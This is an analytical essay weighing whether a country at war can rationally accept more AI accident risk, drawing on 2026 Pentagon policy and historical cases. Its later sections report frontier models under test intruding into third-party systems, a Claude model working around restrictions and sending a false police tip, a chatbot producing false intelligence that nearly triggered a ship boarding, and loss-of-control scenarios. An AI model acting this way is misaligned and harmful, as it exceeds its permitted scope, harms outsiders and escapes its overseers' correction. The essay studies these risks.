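# Whether accepting higher AI accident risk to win a war is rational

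## What the question asks

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (the Trump administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), sent military leaders a new strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). He told them to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war" and to treat the danger of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). An AI system is aligned when it pursues the aims its makers or users intended. The natural reading is that Hegseth was telling the military to tolerate some chance that its AI will do the wrong thing, because being late would be worse.

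The question is whether it is rational for a country at war to accept a higher risk of an AI accident in order to win. Governments at war have long run risks that they would refuse in peace, because defeat is worse than most accidents. That reasoning may not apply to AI. A badly tested aircraft mostly kills the people who fly it, but an AI system that escaped human control could harm the country that built it, the enemy, neutral countries and civilians everywhere.

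### What the Pentagon has ordered

Hegseth's memorandum is mostly about getting AI to the troops sooner. It directs the Pentagon's AI office to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the military can field the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and it makes this a main criterion for buying models. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring. One of the seven showcase projects is to develop AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, to manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Officials must measure how fast they deploy AI and how much people use it, but the memorandum includes no measure of accidents.

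All of this concerns how the Pentagon adopts AI models. The 30-day period starts when a company releases a model to the public, after it has trained the model and done whatever safety testing it will do. The Pentagon can therefore shorten only its own checking. Hegseth gave no orders about how companies train their most advanced models and did not discuss a system escaping human control, so it would be unfair to treat the line about imperfect alignment as a considered judgment on that danger. But the line is a general principle, and a government could apply it to that danger in a real war.

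A real war came within two months. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. They object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys, though they do not oppose speed and think many of the old barriers deserved to go. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the showcase projects.

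The Navy has since planned for looser rules in wartime. Its July 2026 strategy repeats the sentence about imperfect alignment nearly word for word, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*. The U.S. Navy's announcement, *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), commits the service to "push risk determinations to the lowest level". DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that a new AI War Council, due by the end of December 2026, will "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on sharing data, classifying it and deploying AI. This lets officials debate exceptions calmly before any fighting starts, but a safeguard may then lapse automatically in circumstances that nobody on the council foresaw.

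The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy also wants language models and AI agents aboard warships, where they must keep working after an enemy cuts communications. That would also cut the ship off from anyone ashore who was monitoring the models.

In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for faster adoption but also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllable as meaning that people can monitor the system and correct it. It also requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. That rule makes sense as protection against a supplier withdrawing in the middle of a war. But it also prevents a developer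 who finds a dangerous flaw from withdrawing the model on its own, so the government needs its own people who can recognize the flaw and act on it.

Those people are scarce. Kane and Chaudhry point out that Trump's memorandum named no office to do this work and directed no money to it. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that Government Accountability Office auditors found the division responsible for the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April. Meanwhile, the push toward autonomy continues. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described guidance that set deadlines for a new command Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

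### Frontier AI and how it goes wrong

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. Older military AI did one job, such as spotting vehicles in photographs. A general-purpose model can "perform a wide variety of tasks" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), so a model that helps office workers with their email can also help plan air strikes. Because it has so many uses, its makers cannot list in advance all the ways it might fail.

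Accident risk is the chance that an AI system's own behavior or faults will cause serious harm that nobody intended. It does not include an enemy's deliberate use of AI to do harm. Safety work is what developers and users do to keep accident risk down, such as testing a model before release, releasing it in stages, monitoring it in use and doing alignment research. Some of this work has no close parallel in other engineering. For example, developers look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and researchers use some AI systems to oversee others.

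A misaligned system pursues aims other than those its makers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, developers can reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right without making it right more often. Second, a system can learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Similarly, a military system trained on exercises in which every fast boat was hostile might perform perfectly in those exercises but then treat a fishing fleet as hostile.

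Loss of control is worse because people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 safety report's strict definition for planning emergency responses. Under that definition, AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people might keep control of a misaligned system through sufficient safety measures. Safety work therefore includes both making systems less likely to have bad aims and limiting what a system with bad aims can do. A government that cuts the work on limits is relying on the work on aims having succeeded.

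People can also lose control without any system resisting them. Researchers call it passive loss of control when people hand over more and more decisions because competitors are doing the same, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise treats misalignment as only one of many routes to loss of control. War seems conducive to the passive kind, since each officer who lets the machine decide faster has a good reason to do so in their own situation.

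Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself, and judged the overall case "weakly plausible". They stress that this is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. Many of the experiments took place in artificial settings, and the systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, well behind the frontier of late 2026. These studies are not enough to determine whether the chance of losing control of a particular model in a particular war is one in ten or one in a million, and any argument about whether to run the risk has to account for that uncertainty. Loss of control is also the extreme case. Some AI failures hurt only the side using the system, and others do their damage by provoking people to escalate.

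### What accepting more risk looks like

A war cabinet will probably face narrower, more reasonable-sounding choices than an explicit vote to accept more AI accident risk. For example, testers might want three months when commanders can give them only two weeks. The armed forces might want a model everywhere at once when its developer had planned to release it to a few users first. Someone might propose switching off a monitor that pauses suspicious actions because it slows operations down. Someone might also propose letting an agent act without human approval for each step, because an agent that waits loses to one that does not.

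Each of these changes removes a different protection, and the protections can partly substitute for one another. Careful monitoring can catch some of the problems that a short test missed, but if a government removes the monitoring too, nothing catches them. The changes also differ in how easily a government could undo them. It can switch a monitor back on in an afternoon, but recalling a model from hundreds of ships, some of them out of contact, is much harder.

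Where an AI system is used matters as much as how well people have tested it. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the surrounding systems are, how many resources the AI can access, and how much it is permitted to do. War increases all three. They also report that testing before release has become harder because models can more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Cutting testing from three months to two weeks therefore shortens a process that was already unreliable.

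The Pentagon's 30-day target applies only after a model's public release. The question is harder when a government asks a developer to skip safety work on an unreleased model more capable than any now public. Less is known about such a model, and the skipped work matters more.

### Rational for whom

Someone who asks whether it is rational to accept a higher risk of AI accidents to win a war may be asking whether the choice serves the country, whether it serves the leaders who make it, or whether it is morally permissible. The answers can differ, and a good deal of disagreement probably comes from people answering different questions.

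From the national standpoint, a choice is rational if, given honest estimates of the probabilities, it leaves the country better off on average than the alternatives would. Only effects on the country count, so deaths abroad matter only to the extent that they affect it.

A leader's decision to run a risk is poor evidence that the country should have run it, because leaders have interests of their own. A ruler who expects to lose office or die after a defeat may find almost any gamble attractive, including one that is terrible for the nation. Private interests can also make leaders more cautious, as when a minister fears being blamed for an accident more than sharing the blame for a defeat.

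Whether the gamble is morally permissible is a separate question from whether it is rational. From an impartial standpoint, the effects on everyone count equally, wherever they live. A farmer in Bolivia would suffer in a worldwide AI catastrophe but might gain almost nothing from either side's victory. Some stricter moral views would forbid imposing certain dangers on people who never agreed to them, even when the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. So a general who calls the gamble rational and a critic who calls it wrong do not necessarily contradict each other.

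Hegseth says that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, but he doesn't address whose losses should count. Comparing these risks requires deciding that first, because moving too slowly mainly endangers the United States, while imperfect alignment could harm anyone.

### A war is different from a race

Hegseth described military AI as a "race" and, in the same memorandum, put the department on a "wartime footing". The two ideas are easy to confuse, but most of the literature on trading AI safety for speed is about races, in which companies or countries compete in peacetime to build the most capable system first. Conclusions about such races may not apply to a war.

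The case for taking risks is stronger in a war than in a peacetime AI race because the harm from losing is more concrete. People are already dying, and the losing side could lose territory or its government. In peacetime, the harm from coming second is often unclear, since the loser may catch up, buy the technology or live with being behind. The strongest case for hurrying in peacetime rests on a forecast that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

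Other differences weaken it. A more capable model cannot help win a war if it arrives after the ceasefire. The outcome of some wars depends on ships, ammunition and geography, which better software may not change in time. Enemies also find it harder than peacetime rivals to exchange warnings about a dangerous system or agree to slow down together, so each may have to act on guesses about what the other is doing. An argument for or against hurrying in a peacetime race therefore needs further support before it applies to a war.

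### A war over Taiwan

Taiwan governs itself, but China claims it. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend the island but arms it and might fight for it. Suppose China blockades Taiwan and then attempts a landing, US forces intervene, and after a few weeks one side believes it is losing. That side has a frontier model, more capable than any in public use, that could help it find targets, break into enemy networks and plan operations faster than human staff can. The developers want three more months for safety work. The government proposes two weeks, after which the model would get wide access to military networks and be monitored less.

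Either the United States or China could be the side making the choice. American plans are easier to quote because Washington publishes more of them, but The Decoder notes that Georgetown University researchers who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests found Beijing testing AI for cyber defense, ship tracking and finding targets. Each government would know that the other might be facing the same decision. The scenario also assumes that a model that escaped control would do harm beyond the theater of war, including to the side that released it.

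## The ordinary case for bearing more risk in war

When Hegseth told the military to approach risk as if it were at war, he was relying on an argument much older than AI. In its strongest form it runs:

1. Defeat would be very bad for the country.
2. Taking the risk makes victory more likely.
3. The expected gain from a better chance of victory exceeds the expected harm from an accident.
4. So the country should take the risk.

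"Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 lives is an expected loss of five.

A government can accept more risk in war without caring less about safety. It applies the same standard as in peacetime, but delay does more harm. A peacetime air force can ground a new aircraft for six months with little harm, so even a small danger justifies the delay. In a war, soldiers may die during those six months because the aircraft is not available.

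### A simple test

The third premise amounts to an inequality:

gain in the chance of winning × cost of defeat > added chance of an accident × harm of the accident

The harm of defeat here means how much worse defeat would be than victory. Both sides of the inequality must be in the same unit, and a rough example can use lives.

Suppose the United States has a new AI system in the Taiwan war that aims the missiles defending an air base. Engineers want two more months to check that it can tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, but commanders want it now. These numbers are invented. Defeat would be as bad for the United States as losing 20,000 lives, and having the system now raises the chance of victory by one percentage point, for an expected gain of 200 lives. Skipping the tests raises the chance that the system shoots down an American transport with 100 people aboard from 5% to 25%,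 for an expected loss of 20 lives. The expected gain is ten times the expected loss, so the commanders should get the system now.

But one percentage point is a lot to expect from the defenses of a single air base. If the real figure were a twentieth of a point, the expected gain would be ten lives and the conclusion would reverse. The commanders know how many people a transport carries, but they are much less sure how much one weapon will affect the outcome of a war. Because so many lives depend on that outcome, even a small error in their estimate would greatly change the expected gain.

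The test also compares only two options. If the crew could switch the system off while friendly transports were landing, they might keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the danger. Skipping the tests and leaving the system on all day would then be a bad choice, even though it beats waiting two months.

### Nimitz before Midway

In May 1942 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, learned that Japan's main carrier force was coming to attack Midway, an American atoll northwest of Hawaii. As Navy Times recounts, a Japanese submarine had put the carrier *Saratoga* out of action in January, and the *Lexington* had sunk in the Battle of the Coral Sea in May. The *Yorktown* reached Pearl Harbor on May 27, badly damaged. That left Nimitz with two carriers in full working order. Parshall (2022), in *What WAS Nimitz Thinking?*, reports that he was willing to fight as many as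 five enemy carriers with those two if the *Yorktown*'s repairs took too long. The *Yorktown* was ready in time, and three American carriers faced four Japanese ones.

Nimitz told his commanders to follow "the principle of calculated risk". They were to avoid "exposure of your force to attack by superior enemy forces" unless they had a good prospect of doing the enemy greater damage (quoted in The National Interest, *The Most Complete Naval Victory*). *Deconstructing Nimitz's Principle of Calculated Risk* (Rubel 2015) explains that a commander takes a calculated risk when he goes ahead without being sure of success, after analyzing the situation and the consequences of failure.

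Nimitz had unusually good information for his calculation. According to the U.S. Navy's *Midway's Strategic Lessons* (2013), radio intelligence gave him a very good idea of Japanese intentions, while the Japanese commander could only guess where the American fleet was. Bombers and flying boats could also operate from Midway itself, so his odds were better than the count of carriers suggests. American aircraft sank all four Japanese carriers, and the United States lost the *Yorktown*. Nimitz's information beforehand is better evidence that the gamble was wise than the victory is, since bad gambles sometimes pay off.

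The Royal Australian Air Force judges that the United States would probably have won the war even if Japan had won at Midway, because American industry could replace the carriers. This made the risk of fighting there easier to bear, but it also means that winning the battle raised the chance of winning the war by less than dramatic accounts suggest.

### The Army's rules for risk

Nimitz was risking defeat in battle rather than an accident, but the US Army now puts both kinds of risk through the same procedure. Under its *Risk Management* (2021), leaders accept a risk only if the potential benefit outweighs the potential loss. Commanders "need not be risk averse" and may order even high-risk operations when the benefits are large enough, but they must refuse any risk that contributes little to the mission or endangers lives needlessly. The rule against needless risk fills a gap in the simple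 test by making officers look for a safer way to get the same result.

Planners grade a danger by looking up its probability and severity in a table. Probability has five levels, from unlikely to frequent, and severity has four, from negligible to catastrophic. If an officer cannot reduce the danger to a level the commander has said is tolerable, the decision goes to someone more senior.

Both estimates rest largely on experience. Planners ask how often something similar has happened to others in similar situations and how bad it was. For example, an event counts as "likely" if it would happen at some point in about 1,000 exposures without proper precautions. The Army has plenty of experience with soldiers firing their weapons by mistake, so it can estimate that danger fairly well.

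The method works less well for dangers that have never happened, or that could be far worse than anything in the records. The most severe grade, catastrophic, covers both the death of one soldier and the complete failure of a mission, and the end of the United States would get the same grade. When planners judge an event unlikely, they "assume it will not occur", though they accept that it could. That assumption is reasonable for the Army's own example, ammunition exploding in its container during transport, but it would be reckless for a small chance of losing control of a frontier AI model.

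Even in ordinary operations, officers do not always follow the procedure well. *The Application of the U S Army RM Process is Broken*, a U.S. Army paper by an officer, argues that the procedure "is not working effectively" and suggests that a lack of education about it may be one reason.

### The deaths accepted in aircrew training

Aircrew training in the Second World War is a clearer case of a government knowingly accepting more accidents. According to *Expect Rise in Air Accidents*, the War Department announced that the accident rate would rise because the average pilot in training would have less experience and would be preparing for modern air combat.

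The Army Air Forces recorded 52,651 aircraft accidents in the continental United States between December 1941 and August 1945, with 14,903 deaths. Mireles (2024), in *Fatal Army Air Forces Aviation Accidents in the United States, 1941-1945*, counts more than 15,530 deaths, perhaps because he includes people on the ground and about 300 more fatal accidents. Both totals include deaths on transport flights as well as in training.

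The official figures, for years ending June 30, show what happened to the risk of flying. The 1940 figures also include flying overseas.

| Year | Accidents per 100,000 flying hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Deaths per 100,000 hours | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 51 | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| 1942 | 74 | 8 | 14 | 1,096 |
| 1943 | 70 | 8 | 19 | 4,209 |
| 1944 | 54 | 6 | 14 | 5,616 |
| 1945 | 42 | 5 | 15 | 3,719 |

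Deaths rose mostly because the Army flew more, roughly 40 times as many hours in 1944 as in 1940. But each hour also became more dangerous. At the 1940 death rate, the same amount of wartime flying would have killed a little over 9,000 people, so the higher rate accounts for between 5,000 and 6,000 of the deaths. Some of those came from the switch to larger aircraft, which had more people aboard when they crashed.

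The flying accident rate in 1942 was well above that of 1940. TIME's *Glad to be Wrong* reported at the time that the rate for the first eight months of 1942 was slightly lower than the average for 1930 to 1940, but that average was high because flying had been much more dangerous in the early 1930s. Later in the war, TIME's *Death in Training* reported official figures showing that deaths among student pilots had risen from 13 in every 1,000 before the war to 20.

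In return, the country got an air force. *Personnel, Training and Crews* records 193,440 graduates of the advanced pilot courses between July 1939 and August 1945. The test depends on how many fewer there would have been if the Army had trained more slowly and carefully, which is hard to know. Still, the United States could not have fought the air war with the few thousand pilots it was training in 1940. The case for accepting some extra deaths seems strong, even if it is unclear how many were justified.

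The Army also got better at preventing accidents. The overall rate may have fallen partly because far fewer beginners were flying by 1945, but the rate also fell for individual types of aircraft. The B-26 bomber had 162 accidents per 100,000 hours in 1942, 65 in 1943 and 31 in the first eight months of 1945. The B-17's rate fell by more than half over the same period. More experienced pilots probably explain part of this, but *TIME* also credited close command and painstaking safety education.

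### What made the argument sound

The argument worked at Midway and in aircrew training partly because of four conditions that do not appear in the test.

American leaders risked American ships and aircrew to win the war, so the harm fell mainly on the side that chose the risk and stood to gain from it. The government therefore had a reason to take nearly all of the harm into account, although this did not make the choice fair to each trainee who died.

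The harm was also smaller than that of defeat. When an accident would be much less bad than losing the war, a country can rationally accept a fairly high chance of one for a modestly better chance of winning. As the harm approaches that of defeat, the acceptable chance of an accident becomes much smaller. If an accident would be as bad as defeat, the risk is worth taking only if it raises the chance of winning by more than it raises the chance of an accident.

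The country could recover by building more carriers and training more pilots. The ability to recover matters because expected values are most useful to someone who makes many gambles. An air force that runs thousands of training flights will get close to the average result, and faster training can save more lives than are lost in crashes. But a government cannot count on later successes to make up for a loss that leaves nobody able to try again.

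Finally, the Army could learn from accidents. It could investigate a crash, change how it trained pilots, and see whether the next thousand flights went better. The policy could therefore be sound even if the Army's early estimates of the danger were wrong.

Weapons that spread through air, water or living bodies put these conditions under more strain.

### British gas at Loos

On September 25, 1915, the British Army used poison gas for the first time, against German lines near Loos in northern France. One senior British commander had favored delaying the offensive, according to *The Battle of Loos, 1915*. The army planned to release 140 tons of chlorine from 5,100 cylinders, enough to overwhelm the primitive German gas masks. In places the wind blew the gas back into the British trenches. The University of Glasgow's *The Fallen* calls the result "a disastrous failure" and says the gas also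 hung over the ground British troops had to cross. The National Army Museum quotes an officer who could not see his landmarks in the German line through the gas.

*World War I Battle Of Loos* and *The Battle of Loos, 1915* both give 2,632 British gas casualties, and the first reports that seven of them died. Both are short popular histories, so the match may only mean that they used the same earlier count. They explain the casualties differently, and *World War I Battle Of Loos* puts much of the blame on poor British gas masks. Unless the count is badly wrong, gas caused a small part of the British losses, which totaled 59,247 men killed, wounded or missing in the whole battle, against about 26,000 Germans.

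Loos fits least well with the condition that the side running the risk should also gain from it. The wind that hurt the British also removed much of the benefit they had hoped to get from the gas. The simple test treats the gain and the accident as separate, so a planner using it might have counted the full benefit of the gas and subtracted a few casualties, without noticing that the casualties would come on the days when the benefit disappeared. British troops did break into the German positions on the first day, but by September 28 the Germans had pushed them back to where they started.

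The other conditions were mostly met. Seven deaths were a tiny harm compared with losing the war, and the army could recover from them. It could also learn from the failure by watching the wind more closely or firing gas in shells that landed well away from its own men.

### Japanese germ warfare in Zhejiang

In 1942 the Japanese army campaigned in the Chinese provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangxi, where local people had helped American airmen escape after a bombing raid on Japan. Unit 731, the army's biological warfare unit, used the campaign to spread disease. Akarinohon's *Zhejiang Jiangxi Campaign* describes cholera, typhoid, dysentery and plague-carrying fleas, along with nearly 300 pounds of paratyphoid and anthrax for poisoning food and wells during the army's withdrawal. Near the city of Jinhua, Japanese soldiers mistakenly advanced into an area their own side had contaminated.

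It is unclear how many of them fell ill. Akarinohon gives 10,000 sick and more than 1,700 dead, while EBSCO's *Unit 731* mentions only "more than one thousand" soldiers infected with cholera. Historians usually trace the higher figures to a Japanese prisoner who told American interrogators what he had seen in army records. He may have misremembered them, but the army also had reasons to undercount, since the accident was embarrassing. The weapon probably infected at least a thousand of its users, and perhaps ten times as many.

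The number of Chinese victims is much less certain. EBSCO reports estimates of 30,000 to more than 500,000 deaths from field tests on the Chinese population across the whole program. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* says the attacks in Zhejiang are among the best documented but that casualty figures remain contested. Unit 731 meant to make people ill, so these deaths were not accidental. Even the lowest estimate is several times the highest figure for Japanese soldiers.

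So most of the people the disease killed were not on the side that chose the weapon, and a Japanese officer who counted only Japanese losses would have left them out. Recovery was also harder than after a chlorine attack. Chlorine drifts away within hours, but a contaminated well stays dangerous after the attackers have forgotten about it or failed to warn the next unit, and an infected person can pass the disease on.

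The Japanese army learned from the accident. EBSCO reports that Unit 731 afterward concentrated on putting diseases into bombs and artillery shells, which would release them farther from its own troops. This made the weapon safer for its users but also more useful against everyone else, so learning from accidents is less reassuring when the people learning care only about their own side.

### The American renunciation of 1969

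On November 25, 1969, US President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. He limited research to defensive work, such as vaccines, and ordered plans to dispose of existing stocks. He said these weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

An epidemic like that would break three of the conditions. It could reach Americans, their allies and neutral countries as well as the enemy. It could be worse than losing most wars, and no government could call it back. The fourth would not help much either, because a country cannot sensibly plan to learn from its first global epidemic. Nixon renounced biological weapons before they had caused one.

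His decision shows that a government can give up a whole class of weapon in the middle of a war, as the United States did during the Vietnam War, partly because the weapon's harm might spread too far. But biological weapons were not going to win that war. They acted slowly and depended on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction. By the simple test, the added chance of victory was close to zero, so almost any danger outweighed it. A government that saw a biological weapon as its only way to avoid defeat would have found the choice much harder.

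## Which AI failures stay on one side and which reach everyone

Nixon could renounce biological weapons as a class because any contagious disease might spread beyond its target. AI failures differ much more from one another. The same model might misread a radar signal, put a false claim into an intelligence report or, if the people most worried about AI are right, escape human control. A government at war may have good reason to tolerate some misread radar signals but very little reason to tolerate an escape.

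It therefore helps to sort failures by who gets hurt and how:

- A contained failure harms the side using the system or people on its immediate battlefield.
- An escalating failure does its main harm by provoking people to start or widen a war.
- A shared catastrophe is so wide that victor, loser and bystanders all suffer it. Loss of control is the main example.

"Contained" describes where the harm falls. The harm can still be large, since a battlefield can include a town full of civilians.

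In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) similarly distinguishes risks that mostly affect the people directly involved from risks that spill over onto others. Chin also distinguishes direct effects from second-order effects, which are unintended consequences of the direct ones. Nearly all the harm of an escalating failure is second-order, because a false report hurts nobody until someone acts on it. Applying these labels takes judgment. Chin classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as mostly affecting the people directly involved, which seems wrong for a contagious disease.

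### Patriot missiles in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically. In 2003 its software followed fixed rules and had little in common with a modern AI model, but it failed in a way relevant to any automated weapon.

On March 23, 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria for recognizing these missiles were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew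 had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

On April 2, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had tried to prevent a repeat by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. When what looked like a ballistic missile approached, an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, but the system was still set to fire automatically and did so.

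The Patriots were also useful. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that they had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. In the 1991 Gulf War, one missile that a Patriot battery failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers. But the task force noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 2003, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The military was using a system designed for heavy missile attack in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

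The two shootdowns killed three people, all on the side that chose to run the risk. The coalition could replace the aircraft and go on fighting, so these accidents fit the ordinary wartime argument fairly well. They fit its point about learning from accidents less well, since the second shootdown came ten days after the first, despite a deliberate fix. It was also partly luck that the harm stayed on one side. If a battery had destroyed a Russian airliner, the same software error might have caused an international crisis.

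Contained failures can also kill civilians on the other side. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces struck a school. According to Military Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school. There was no official explanation, and it is unclear whether AI contributed to the mistake. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Judging the choice from the national standpoint gives almost no weight to the people in the school, which is a serious limitation of that approach.

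### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

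*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and classified signals intelligence, and it got the cargo wrong. The analyst also had AI write up the answer in the military's usual format, so it looked like any other intelligence report. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake, and stopped the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

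The details of the incident rest on anonymous sources, and no official has publicly confirmed or disputed them. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond either.

One of those sources said the report "almost started a war", a claim that is hard to assess. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* makes the safer prediction that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident. In a close precedent that did not involve AI, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran in 1993. After a weeks-long standoff, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none.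 China was furious, but the two countries did not fight.

Still, inspecting a ship in port by agreement is less dangerous than boarding one by force. A chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo would also be more dangerous in a war over Taiwan. If it wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship near Guam was carrying nuclear warheads, American commanders might sink the ship, and the Chinese government might take this as the start of attacks on its nuclear forces.

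People contributed to the error at every stage. The analyst missed it, and commanders trusted a familiar format. But someone also had time for a second look and caught it. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and the military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. A better model would reduce such errors, but so would a rule requiring analysts to show which claims came from a chatbot. Following that rule would take very little time, so a government could adopt it even in a war it was losing.

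In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (*The Intercept*), Biddle (2026) argues that the ship incident could have led to human extinction, while the accounts of rogue AI that worry the technology industry remain vague. Biddle is right that the incident required no rogue AI. But the path from a boarding to extinction is vague too. China would have had to retaliate, and both governments would have had to keep escalating until they fought a nuclear war that killed everyone.

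AI could also make war more likely without any single error. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can count planes and missiles but cannot easily measure AI capability, so both sides may think they are likely to win. Automation also leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. They grant that AI could help too, for example by monitoring arms control agreements or being less prone to the emotions that distort human decisions.

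The worst escalating failures could be as deadly as a shared catastrophe. A nuclear war would easily meet Chin's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. In an escalating failure, though, people do the killing, so they can also decide to stop. The American and Chinese presidents can talk to each other, and each has reasons to want the other to survive. They could not count on either of these with an AI system that had escaped control.

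### Frontier models that reached outsiders

In 2026, frontier models under test got into computer systems unrelated to the companies testing them. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website, but the public did not learn of it until late September. Cory Alpert argued in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the Australian case raised for the first time the prospect of hostile acts with no political decision behind them.

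On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, its own account of Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect the incident and tell them.

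In all these cases the harm, or at least the trespass, fell on third parties. Hugging Face, the Australian government and the Philadelphia police had not agreed to take part in the tests and had little to gain from them. If companies cannot reliably keep a model's actions inside a test in peacetime, a government should not assume that a hastily tested model will affect only the intended targets in a war.

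None of these incidents meets the strict definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The companies could end the tests, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in response. Nobody has reported that any of the models kept running after its operators tried to stop it. The models also seem to have been pursuing tasks that people had given them. Biddle compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after launch, and objects that many observers took the incidents as evidence of bad intentions. The objection is fair, since unexpected behavior is weak evidence of malice. But loss of control doesn't require malice, only a system whose aims conflict with those of the people trying to correct it.

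The delays are more worrying than the damage because operators can only stop behavior they have noticed. A model that went unnoticed for two months in a war could do far more harm than sending a false tip. It might also cause an escalating failure. Australia, an American ally, had good reason to believe that the breach was an accident, but if an American model broke into a Chinese government network during a blockade of Taiwan, Beijing would probably assume that Washington had ordered it.

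### How a misaligned system could harm everyone

Rendall and colleagues regard losing control of AI as the danger that has no parallel in earlier arms races. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A country that built it first might dominate the others, but if the system escaped control, it might dominate every country, including the one that built it. Several things would have to go wrong for that to happen, and each is open to dispute.

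**The system's aims differ from its makers'.** Training can reward the wrong thing or teach the wrong lesson, as with the agent that kept going to where the coin used to be. For a catastrophe, the system would also need an aim large or lasting enough to be worth a conflict with humans. A model can cheat to pass an immediate test without having such an aim.

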